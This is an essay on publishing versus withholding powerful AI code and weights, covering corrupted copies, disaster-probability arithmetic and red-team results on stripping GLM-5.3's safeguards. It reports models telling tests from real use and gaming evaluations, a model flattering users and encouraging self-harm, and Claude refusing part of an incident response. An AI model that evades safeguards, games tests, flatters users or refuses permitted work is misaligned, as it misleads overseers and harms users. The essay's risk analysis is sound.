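# Publishing or withholding the code of a powerful AI project: corrupted copies, debugging, delay and rivals

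## What is being published, and how the question arose

A team building a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system must decide whether to publish the finished system and its unfinished versions, so that anyone may run and change them, or to keep them private and let outsiders use the system only on the team's terms. Software developers have faced the same choice for decades. For most programs, the main risk of publishing is financial, because others may release a rival product or a bad imitation. A bad version of a sufficiently capable AI system could also harm people who never chose to run it, and some researchers count human extinction among the possible harms.

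Publishing the code lets outsiders find faults that the team missed, and it brings the benefits to more people sooner. But it also makes the system available to people who would remove its safeguards (the training and filters that stop it from helping with harmful tasks) or switch it on before it was safe. Withholding the code keeps the system from these people only as long as the code stays secret, and it may also slow the team down and deprive it of outside help.

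### What a project can publish

"Open" can mean several things in this debate. A project can publish its ideas, meaning its algorithms and findings, usually as papers. It can publish its source code, the instructions that programmers write. Software is open source when anyone may read, run, change and pass on that code. A project can also publish its training data, which is the text, images or other examples the system learned from. Finally, it can publish its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Running the model takes only the weights and a modest amount of code. A model is open-weight when anyone can download the weights, whether or not the training data and code are public. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

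Besides parts of the system itself, a project can disclose its safety methods, the system's capabilities, and what the organisation plans to do with it. A laboratory might publish a better test for dangerous behaviour without releasing any model. Announcing a capability gives competitors no code, but it does show them that the capability is achievable, which may be valuable to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, though its list has no separate entry for weights. So the question "should the project be open?" has no single answer until someone specifies which of these things would be disclosed.

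### Code and weights

In most familiar software the ability is in the code, so somebody who copies the source code of a spreadsheet program has the program. For today's leading AI systems, programmers instead write a fairly short program that sets up a network of adjustable numbers, and another that adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the network predicts its training data well. Abilities such as translating or finding a bug form in the numbers during training rather than being written by hand, and the code does nothing useful before training.

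Someone who holds only the code therefore still needs the data, the computing power, and the skill to keep a long training run from going wrong. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic of training at about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Producing one token with the finished model takes about 2 × N. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

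- Training takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 500 years. A company with 6,000 such chips needs a month.
- Producing one token takes 1.4 × 10^11 operations. Training thus costs as much arithmetic as writing 45 trillion tokens.
- At two bytes each, the weights fill 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk.

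Anyone who downloads the weights gets the product of those 500 chip-years for the price of a disk and a few chips to run the model. The largest models need far more hardware than that, and a system that works through long problems produces many tokens, but training a model still takes vastly more computation than using it.

Who benefits therefore depends on what is published. Ideas and training code are mostly useful to competitors who already have chips and data. Weights are useful to nearly everybody, including people who could never have trained the model. Participants in the early debate talked almost entirely about source code because they expected programmers to write a machine mind by hand, in which case the code would be the AI itself.

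### Corrupted copies

A corrupted copy is a version of a published system that does serious harm because someone altered it, removed its safeguards or ran it before it was safe. The alteration may be deliberate, as when fraudsters train a model to stop refusing their requests or a government rewrites an autonomous system's goals to suit itself. It may also be careless, as when a firm trains a downloaded model further for its own business and damages a safeguard without noticing.

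In the remaining case, nobody alters the code. Suppose a team publishes its code as it goes, then delays launching because its safety tests are incomplete. Everyone who has followed the project has the same code and can decide separately whether to wait. If ten groups have it, the first launch happens when the least patient group chooses, even if the other nine would wait longer.

The definition of a corrupted copy excludes faults in the original system that do harm while the original team is running it, which are ordinary failures of debugging. It also excludes forks, which are separate versions that others develop without the original team's control. Forks are usually harmless and sometimes better than the original. Publishing could plausibly make ordinary faults rarer but corrupted copies more common, and a single figure for "AI accidents" would hide that trade-off.

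### An open-source plan for a self-improving AI

People were arguing about whether to publish the code of a powerful AI project long before any AI system was powerful enough to cause concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), then twenty, tried in *The Plan to Singularity* to describe every step from the software of the day to the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, which he and others called the Singularity. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, sympathisers on a mailing list first heard of the document on 17 September 1999, under the title "Creating the Singularity". Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, announced the full text on 1 January 2000 as a way to start an AI industry from open-source development, with 2010 as the target date.

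The goal was a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. Yudkowsky thought this would take more original programming than any one project could pay for, and that a team working alone would use up its money on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. He therefore wanted the core of the system, which he called Aicore, to be open source like the Linux operating system, so that volunteers would help build it and, above all, test and debug it. He argued that a bright enough idea would bring more programmers to an open project, whereas each bright idea in a closed project is another expense. Companies would then use the core for unglamorous work such as finding bugs in corporate software, and their profits would pay for further improvements.

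Yudkowsky also compared this with the obvious alternative, venture capital. An investor would probably insist on a private design, and the project would get ten full-time developers instead of one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers, which he judged a net loss. He was enthusiastic about publishing other people's code too. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had done well at both game-playing and chip design, and Yudkowsky remarked that a thousand programmers would be playing with it if its source were available. Years later, a commenter on the post *Let's reimplement Eurisko* was glad that the source had never come out and thought that rebuilding the program would do humanity no service.

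Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the prospect of machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected it to lead quickly to weapons that could kill most people and perhaps everyone. He believed AI had to come first, but if nobody intervened, he put even odds on nanotechnology by 2010 and expected AI around 2020. He allowed roughly four years to gain a substantial body of users and six for everything else, though he called all such times wild guesses. On these premises openness was a safety measure, because the years a small private team spent on debugging would bring the world closer to a war it might not survive.

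He knew that open source would limit his control. If his proposed Singularity Institute tried to steer the project by force, for instance by adding clauses to the licence, others might fork it. He preferred to lead by technical excellence and to make the design modular enough that the project could absorb whatever a competitor added.

Yudkowsky welcomed the loss of control in one respect. He feared a board of funders who would lose their nerve when the AI was finally ready, or who would demand unworkable rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. With open code, the engineers could leave and take the project with them. He wanted the Institute's accounts and even its salaries public for the same reason, to make a replacement institute easier to found. But open code would also let engineers leave with the project when the board had sensibly asked for another year of tests.

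### The missing argument about copies

The Plan says very little about dangerous copies, which became a concern in the later debate. Yudkowsky thought that even one of the later public releases might conceivably set off the Singularity, and he wanted such a release to carry almost all the precautions of a finished AI. However, anyone with the source code could delete those precautions. In a passage about modules that patent law might force the project to develop abroad, he proposed that the Institute digitally sign the versions it had approved as safe and uncorrupted, and that the installer check the signature. This would protect users who wanted the genuine version, but it would not stop anyone from deliberately running an altered one.

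The code would also have been hard to recall. Yudkowsky proposed keeping copies of everything in several countries and preparing for anonymous development, in case governments banned AI research. However, he thought the final program might need a rented supercomputer, which would cost a couple of million dollars for a few days. Anyone who copied the code would then have needed the same money.

The oddest gap in his case for open source is that it omits one of his own planning principles, which is to assume that in any large group at least one person will take the undesirable action one is worried about. That principle applies to a crowd of strangers who hold the source code of a self-improving AI. He did worry that crippled versions of Flare, a programming language he was designing for the project, might appear and spoil its reception, so he held back details. He was not worried about crippled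 AIs, because he reasoned that anyone clever enough to build part of Aicore without his help was clever enough to think through the consequences.

The most likely explanation is how Yudkowsky ranked the outcomes. He wrote that humanity could not afford to be picky "about what kind of Singularity we get", because the alternative was destruction by nanotechnology. If almost any superhuman AI would save humanity from that, it hardly matters whose version runs first, and few altered copies would count as corrupted.

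### The reversal

The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. Yudkowsky then added a note at the head of the Plan, declaring much of the document obsolete. He wrote that the Institute did not currently plan to use open-source development, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. His reason was that a better understanding of the problem suggested a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought, so the project might no longer need an industry and a thousand volunteers. He did not cite the danger of giving everyone the code. He added that the old strategy would still be a valid fallback if the problem proved harder after all. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of copies, because a harder problem would not make strangers more trustworthy.

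A year later a correspondent asked why the Institute had not put its work on SourceForge, an open-source hosting site. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, gave three practical reasons. First, open source works best when programmers already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first system of its type. Second, volunteers come only once there is running code that does something interesting, and a general intelligence might require a great deal of work before it did anything. Third, open source suits loosely coordinated contributors, whereas an AI would need a tightly knit team, especially at the start. He was still willing to open the development of tools that others could use.

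It is more striking that the message does not mention copies because it is dated 12 July 2001. A month earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had analysed what design would make an AI benevolent. If a good outcome depends on the design of the AI's goals, it matters a great deal which version people run and who has changed it. He therefore already had the premise of the argument from corrupted copies, but he did not use that argument as a reason for keeping the code private. His reversal is evidence that open source may be a poor way to build a new kind of mind, but it is not an early warning that publishing one is dangerous.

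### Copies, debugging, delay and rivals

The choice depends on four considerations, and the mailing-list arguments of those years had already raised all of them except the danger of corrupted copies. The relevant measure of that danger is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. It depends on how many people could make a corrupted copy, how many of them would, and whether anyone could stop the copy once it was running.

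Debugging is a reason to publish. In a message quoted at length in Arctic Fox's *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (2001), Adrian Tymes urged Yudkowsky to publish his working notes in enough detail for a stranger to build from them. Tymes had once posted a calculator for plasma engines and noticed errors in it only afterward, though nobody else had reported any. So part of the benefit came from putting the work in order for readers, which a team can also do for a small trusted circle. *Open the Future*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, makes the larger claim that crowds of outsiders catch dangerous flaws. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard adds that open design would reassure the public.

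Delay does some harm whether or not the finished system is safe. In the Plan, Yudkowsky counted 150,000 deaths a day around the world, which he expected a successful Singularity to end. On that assumption, a year's delay would mean about 55 million preventable deaths. Delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers, which for him meant nanotechnology. Both harms are smaller if AI would bring less than he hoped, or if secrecy doesn't slow the work.

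Rivals complicate the decision to publish. On 1 September 1999, before the Plan was public, a list member named Billy Brown worried that AI might turn out to be easy and that some misguided group might build it first. In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) observed that in an open-source project, anything that speeds up one's own effort speeds up all the others. An open project therefore cannot use its own discoveries to lengthen its lead over the next developer. This was not an objection to openness while the race was against nanotechnology, because any AI team's progress counted as a gain, but it is a reason to withhold discoveries if the race is against a more reckless AI team.

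## How a published system becomes a dangerous copy

Before a copy of a published system can hurt anyone, someone has to download the system, alter it (or decide to run it unaltered before it is safe), find enough computing power, and put it to a harmful use without being stopped in time. If any of these steps fails, there is no disaster. The danger of a release therefore depends on how hard the steps are and how many people can attempt them.

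### From download to harm

Downloading a published model takes disk space and an internet connection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI, is downloaded over 3 million times a month. A developer can require people to register first, but any registered user can pass the files on to people who haven't registered.

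The next step is to alter the copy. Developers protect a hosted model partly with filters that check requests and answers from outside the model, and anyone who runs their own copy can leave these out. The remaining protection is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which is built into the weights. Removing it takes some skill, but the skill is evidently not rare, since Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also think that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, even one built to resist alteration, so a defence can only make removing them more laborious.

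Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, confirm that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The framework divides potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. Ordinary users cannot edit a large model, but this protects hardly anyone, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone to download.

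Running the copy is the first step that costs a lot of money. Suppose a large model has 700 billion weights at one byte each. The weights alone would fill the memory of nine 80-gigabyte chips, and a working installation might need twelve. At €1.70 per chip-hour, renting twelve chips costs about €20 an hour, or just under €15,000 for a month of continuous use. Most individuals couldn't afford this, but a criminal gang could. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The barrier is lower if somebody hosts a stripped copy and sells access to it, or if a smaller model is good enough. It would be much higher for a system that needed a whole data centre, and the owners of data centres could refuse suspicious customers.

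Then the user has to do something harmful with the model, which must be capable enough to help. The user may also need things that no model supplies. Someone who wants a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill, whereas a hacker needs little more than a target with an unpatched flaw. That is one reason so much of the recent evidence concerns hacking.

With a self-improving AI of the kind Yudkowsky planned, disaster would take fewer steps than this, since one impatient group could cause it just by switching the AI on too early. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that publishing weights makes it worse. They are right about the evidence, but current models are a poor test, because so far nobody has had a model that was safe in its developer's hands and catastrophic when someone else launched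 it early.

### No means of recall

If a closed model turns out to be harmful, its developer can change it or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outsiders found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way. It could delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

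When a developer fixes a fault in a hosted model, every user gets the fix. A fix for published weights reaches only those who choose to install it, and people who want to keep the fault will not. The developer also cannot see how people use the copies, so it may never learn that a repair is necessary.

A team that withholds its weights now can publish them later, but it can't take them back once it has published them. This is a reason to wait when the team is unsure how dangerous its system is, although waiting also has drawbacks.

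Testing before release reduces the uncertainty less than one might hope. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after deployment. The developer of a closed model could still act on the discovery.

Other people can sometimes stop a copy when the developer can't. A website can remove a model stripped of its safeguards, the police can arrest the person running it, and software companies can repair the flaws it would attack. These measures work best against harms that unfold slowly or depend on a known weakness, and they offer little protection against a private copy that does its damage within hours.

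### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that N capable groups hold the system, and that each has a chance q of producing a disastrous copy over the period in question. The chance that any given group does not is 1 − q. If the groups are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If each group has a probability q = 0.1% of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1% with ten groups and about 63% with a thousand.

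| Chance per group (q) | 10 groups | 100 groups | 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

When q is small, P is close to 1 − e^(−Nq), so it depends almost entirely on the product Nq. Making every group ten times more careful has about the same effect as cutting the number of groups to a tenth. This is the core of the case against publishing, because a team that is sure of its own good sense may still be unable to vouch for a thousand strangers, who would have to be extraordinarily careful on average for the risk to stay low.

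N is not the number of downloads. Most of the people behind gpt-oss-120b's 3 million monthly downloads could not produce a disaster if they tried, and some of the downloads are presumably repeats. N counts only the groups with a realistic prospect of getting through every step, and q combines the chances of the separate steps. To take some invented figures, suppose that 10% of capable groups set out to strip or rush the system, half of these get it running, 10% of those attempt something disastrous, and 20% of the attempts succeed before anyone intervenes. Then:

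q = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Lowering the probability of any one step lowers q by the same proportion. If defenders could stop 98% of the attempts instead of 80%, q would fall to 0.01%, and the chance of disaster with a thousand groups would drop from 63% to 9.5%. The formula therefore supports better defences, if they are available, as much as it supports secrecy.

The independence assumption matters because all the groups hold the same system, so if it is capable of causing a disaster for one group, it is capable of causing one for all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the system is harmless, with q equal to zero for every group, or dangerous, with q equal to 0.2%. The average q is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one disaster among a thousand groups is now half of 86%, or 43%. In the extreme case, where either every group causes a disaster or none does,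 the chance of at least one disaster is the same for a thousand groups as for one.

Groups also influence one another. A near miss might frighten the others into caution. But if one group publishes a stripped copy, the work becomes easier for the others, and a group that fears losing a race may hurry because another has begun. Nobody has measured q for a catastrophic harm, and the 63% only illustrates how fast small chances add up.

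The expected number of disasters, Nq, is the more useful figure when a society can suffer a harm, recover, and suffer it again, as with most cyberattacks. For human extinction, only the first disaster counts, so P is the right measure.

### Evidence on removing safeguards

Researchers can study two of these steps, alteration and use, by experiment. They can remove the safeguards from a published model, record the resources this takes, and test what the altered model can do.

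The broad scientific reviews agree that alteration is a serious problem and that nobody has a reliable remedy. Tse and colleagues count the *International AI Safety Report 2026* among the reports that stress its urgency. By their account, the report describes work on tamper-resistant safeguards as promising but says robust ones have so far been hard to achieve. It also allows that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk. Tse and colleagues add that removing safeguards increases a model's dangerous abilities more when the model is larger. If that trend continues, the behaviour of the intact model will be an increasingly poor guide to what its publication makes possible.

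OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. They trained it to browse the web while working on tasks related to creating biological threats, and to solve contest problems that require breaking into a system. They compared the fine-tuned model with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields.

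The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release the model.

The test was well designed because it measured what an able attacker could make of the weights instead of how well the model refused requests. OpenAI also had more skill and computing power than nearly any attacker would have. But the company was judging its own product, and its result was an estimate for 2025. Attackers can keep working on the same weights for years with better methods and tools, including newer models to combine with the old one.

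On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a general-purpose coding model that had become unusually good at hacking. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company delayed public release by about two weeks for security checks and described several layers of protection, including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Critics doubted that these would hold once the model was downloaded. A framework that Z.ai's staff later wrote with Concordia AI mostly supports the critics, stating that safety training is the only developer mitigation that still applies once weights are public.

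Anthropic, an American company that sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, published tests of GLM-5.3 at the end of September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but never worked against Anthropic's own model, Claude, with its safeguards in place. The team also produced an altered version of GLM-5.3. According to TecnoAndroid's *GLM-5.3 di Z.ai*, this version refused between 2% and 12% of harmful requests on three safety benchmarks, down from over 90% before the change. The work took about 2,200 chip-hours, including checks, and cost about €3,800. Anthropic thought an experienced group could do it for about €1,000.

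Training a model of 70 billion weights takes 500 chip-years, or 4.4 million chip-hours, which is two thousand times as much as stripping GLM-5.3, one of the leading open-weight models. Making a stripped copy therefore takes very little computing compared with training the original system. This also undermines the idea that only well-resourced actors can alter a large model, though they may still be the only ones who can run it on a large scale.

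Removing the safeguards is more serious because it apparently left the model capable. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the altered version still performed most of its normal tasks. She also reports that the original GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, for $20.40.

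Anthropic would gain if customers or governments turned against open weights, so its findings should be compared with other people's. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warned in its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a separate test by Irregular, an AI security firm. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 multi-stage attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

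Irregular used the official version of GLM-5.3, with its safety training intact. The model refuses over 90% of harmful requests on a benchmark but refused none of the realistic attack tasks, so its criteria for refusing must be odd. Perhaps it classified the scenarios as authorised security testing, which Z.ai had meant it to allow. If so, an attacker might not need to alter the model, though doing so was already cheap.

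There is also reason to discount some of the hacking results. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that when Irregular asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source software, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Part of the model's apparent skill at finding flaws was therefore familiarity with the software. Irregular had seen the same habit in closed models. Memorisation does not account for the results in the multi-stage scenarios, where the model had to move between machines and recover from failed approaches.

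Z.ai replied within hours. According to TecnoAndroid, Li Zixuan, Z.ai's head of global operations, said that companies widely use its models to defend themselves and that GLM-5.3 had, by the company's own count, helped to protect 389 open-source projects and found 4,249 flaws. A better documented case from July also favours Z.ai. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain an intrusion by OpenAI's models after Claude had refused part of the work because of its safeguards.

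The reply, as reported, is about benefits and does not dispute the cost of stripping the model or the refusal rates. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. The two companies disagree mainly about whether the benefits or the harms are larger, and neither has measured this.

### How much does a release add?

Defenders of open models object that experiments of this kind measure the wrong thing. They argue that a model that explains how to commit a crime adds danger only if criminals could not already get the explanation elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this objection into the framework of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask researchers to specify a threat, establish what risk and defences existed without open models, and show what the open model adds. Researchers should also consider how easily society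 could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not done enough to establish any marginal risk.

The formula can also give the marginal risk of a release. Suppose that before the release each of a thousand groups had a 0.05% chance of causing a disaster by other means, which made the chance of at least one disaster 39%. If the release raises each group's chance to 0.1%, the total rises to 63%, so the release adds 24 percentage points. If each group's chance had already been 0.09%, the release would add only 4 points. An opponent of publication who blames the release for the full 63% in either case is including risk that existed before it.

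In one area the marginal risk was real well before 2026. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. This large-scale misuse isn't a catastrophe in the sense of the formula, but it shows that some people will take every step from download to harm when the tool is good enough.

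The objection still looked strong for hacking in the summer of 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, in July. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. An attacker who downloaded Kimi K3 seemed to gain little of the ability that worried people.

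GLM-5.3 followed in August. Different testers may have used different settings, so one result can't simply be subtracted from the other, but Anthropic's other comparisons point in the same direction. On Anthropic's internal benchmark for taking control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks, and GLM-5.2 on none. CNA reports that Z.ai built both from the same base model and trained the later one in longer and more varied task environments. GLM-5.2 therefore already had the base needed for the more dangerous model, and Z.ai brought out the ability with further training. An outsider with enough money and skill might do the same to a published model, so testing only the release-day version can underestimate the danger.

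The marginal risk also depends on the comparison, which should be with the best tool a criminal could actually have used in August without GLM-5.3. By that measure, the release probably added a good deal of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 adds almost nothing compared with Mythos Preview, with 50 successes to Mythos's 56, but Anthropic gave Mythos only to organisations it had vetted. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 has a similar weakness, since o3 was available only behind OpenAI's own safeguards. Criminals can try to trick closed models that are sold to the public, and people do misuse such models, but the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed on Claude in Anthropic's tests.

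It is much less certain how much harm the extra ability will cause. Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments, not on live systems. GLM-5.3 also remains behind the best closed models. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 Irregular scenarios, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical. Defenders also had some warning. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. A stripped copy can't exploit any that have since been repaired.

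Judging each release by its marginal risk can hide the total risk of a series of releases. The first open model with a new ability may add a lot of risk, but the next one with the same ability adds very little, because the first is already available. If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates for hacking, every developer can also argue that someone else would soon release a similar model anyway. Tse and colleagues warn that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up. Ten releases that each add an independent 1% chance of disaster produce a combined chance of 9.6%. Comparing each release only with the previous one would miss this, so someone has to compare them with the original baseline.

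### A good fork beside a bad one

In 2010, long before these experiments, commenters on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, argued about whether open source protects the public from a badly motivated team. One side held that it does, because if the project turned out to be unethical, others could fork the code into an ethical version. The other side replied that an ethical version would not stop the unethical version from running.

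The first argument works for most software. In 2010 a group of developers unhappy with the management of OpenOffice, a free office suite, forked it to create LibreOffice. Users who preferred the new version could switch, and those who stayed with the old one harmed nobody else. Switching to a good fork would not protect anyone from a corrupted copy of a powerful AI, because that copy could harm people who don't use it.

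Besides offering an alternative, a good fork might find and repair the flaws that the bad copy would exploit, as Li says GLM-5.3 is doing, or help contain an attack in progress, as GLM-5.2 did at Hugging Face. This would lower q for all the other groups. But by the formula, if publication increases the number of capable holders from ten to a thousand, and good forks halve each holder's chance of causing a disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, the total chance of a disaster still rises from 1% to 39%. To keep it at 1%, the defenders would have to cut each holder's chance by a factor of a hundred.

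That may be possible where defence is easy and one repair protects everybody who installs it. It seems much less likely with a system that could do irreversible damage soon after someone switches it on. The good and bad forks would start from the same code on the same day, and the people who meant to do safety tests first would fall behind.

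## Whether outside scrutiny finds faults faster

Some outsiders who receive a published system will look for its faults and report them. If they find dangerous faults much sooner than the team would have alone, publishing could make the original system safer, a benefit to weigh against the risk of corrupted copies. This is the main safety argument for open source, and it predates its use for AI.

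### Enough eyeballs

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the argument its best-known form in the 1990s, after watching volunteers build Linux. His slogan was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In his chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he put it more carefully, saying that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will pin down almost every problem quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder than understanding it.

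Raymond argues that a crowd can divide up debugging more easily than programming. Programmers who write parts of one system must agree on how the parts fit together. If they all have to talk to one another, N people form N × (N − 1) / 2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. People looking for bugs hardly need to talk to one another, because each can report to a small core team. They also use the program in different ways and have different skills, so a fault that baffles one may be obvious to another.

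Raymond (2002), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, argues that testers who can see the source code send better bug reports. Testers without the code describe symptoms and often forget to say how to reproduce them, while those who have it may be able to point to the faulty line. Because a single fault can cause half a dozen different symptoms, one such report may resolve several complaints.

His main evidence was Linux, which ran for months or years without a crash although hundreds of people had worked on it. That is good evidence about crashes, which everybody notices. But a security hole may cause no trouble until someone attacks it, so a million users may never find it.

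### The argument applied to AI

Yudkowsky had wanted volunteers to debug his seed AI, mainly because he could not afford to pay for the work. Hibbard, in *Open Source AI* (2008), wanted outside readers for safety. He was responding to Yudkowsky's later hope of proving mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to people as it changed itself. Hibbard doubted this was possible, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and nobody can prove what it will achieve there. Without a guarantee, he thought it next best to have as many intelligent people as possible examine the design. Even if someone produced a proof, others would have to check it for errors and confirm that the real system met its conditions.

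Hibbard also wanted outsiders to watch the builders. The designers of a superhuman AI would be acting on behalf of all humanity, whether they liked it or not, and would be strongly tempted to serve themselves. An open design would make it harder for them to hide it if they did.

He conceded that malicious or incompetent people could use an open design to build harmful AIs, but he argued that benign and competent people should outcompete them, and that the good AIs should then stop the bad ones. His plan needed time, and he expected years or even decades between human-level AI and an explosive increase in intelligence, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world. He thought democratic governments would use that time to win the race. But only the first copy of a trained model has to go through this learning, since the others can start with the same weights.

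Hibbard's evidence was his own experience with Vis5D, a three-dimensional visualisation program that he made open source in 1989. None of his fears about it came true, and strangers were surprisingly generous. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. A hostile user also could not have done much harm with Vis5D.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) applied Linus's Law, the idea that bugs are easier to find when more people examine the code, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They were building an open-source AGI called OpenCog. In their experience, closed projects seldom got as much criticism as open ones, and outside theorists could not find specific flaws in a design they couldn't see. They also distrusted secret elites, because someone might subvert their leaders or a member might defect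 with the code.

Goertzel and Pitt did not claim to have proved their case, and they acknowledged that terrorists might fork an open project. They were somewhat reassured that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and on the internet, apparently because few people who join such groups can turn it into working technology. This is much less reassuring when a project publishes its weights, because whoever downloads a finished model doesn't have to do the engineering.

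Ben Goertzel returned to the subject in *Transparent AGI* (2016), replying to some critics who thought that a small, carefully chosen team would build a better AGI than a crowd could. He argued that such a team can always fork the open code, use everybody else's work, and perfect it in its own way. This is a good answer to the worry that openness lowers the quality of the best version, but it doesn't address the worst one. The careful team must also either publish its improvements, which makes them available to careless groups, or withhold them and become a closed project that started from open code.

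Goertzel allowed that secrecy might be reasonable if AGI depended on a simple trick that gave anyone who knew it far better performance, and if one trusted the people who knew it. But he expected AGI to emerge from many different components, which many specialists could improve and departing employees would leak anyway. Today's models fit neither description well. They take years of work by many people, but the finished weights resemble the trick because anyone who copies them gets the performance at once.

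### Anderson's model of attack and defence

Attackers can read open code too. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under standard assumptions, attackers and defenders gain equally from it.

He started from a model that engineers use to predict software failures. A program has many bugs, some of which turn up every few minutes and others once in a thousand years. If bug number i turns up at an average rate of E_i per test, the chance that it is still undetected after t tests is e^(−E_i × t). Testing therefore removes the common bugs first and leaves the rare ones. When there are enough bugs of widely different rarity, the failure rate from all the remaining ones is roughly

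failure rate ≈ K / t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with, and a lower K means better code. Doubling the testing time halves the failure rate. This fits what engineers have long observed, which is that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

Suppose that bugs are λ times harder to find without the source code. If the program is closed, t hours of outside testing do only as much good as t/λ hours with the source. That leaves more bugs in the program, but attackers without the source also need λ times as long to find each one. They find flaws at a rate of

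(1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

which is the rate for an open program. The two λs cancel.

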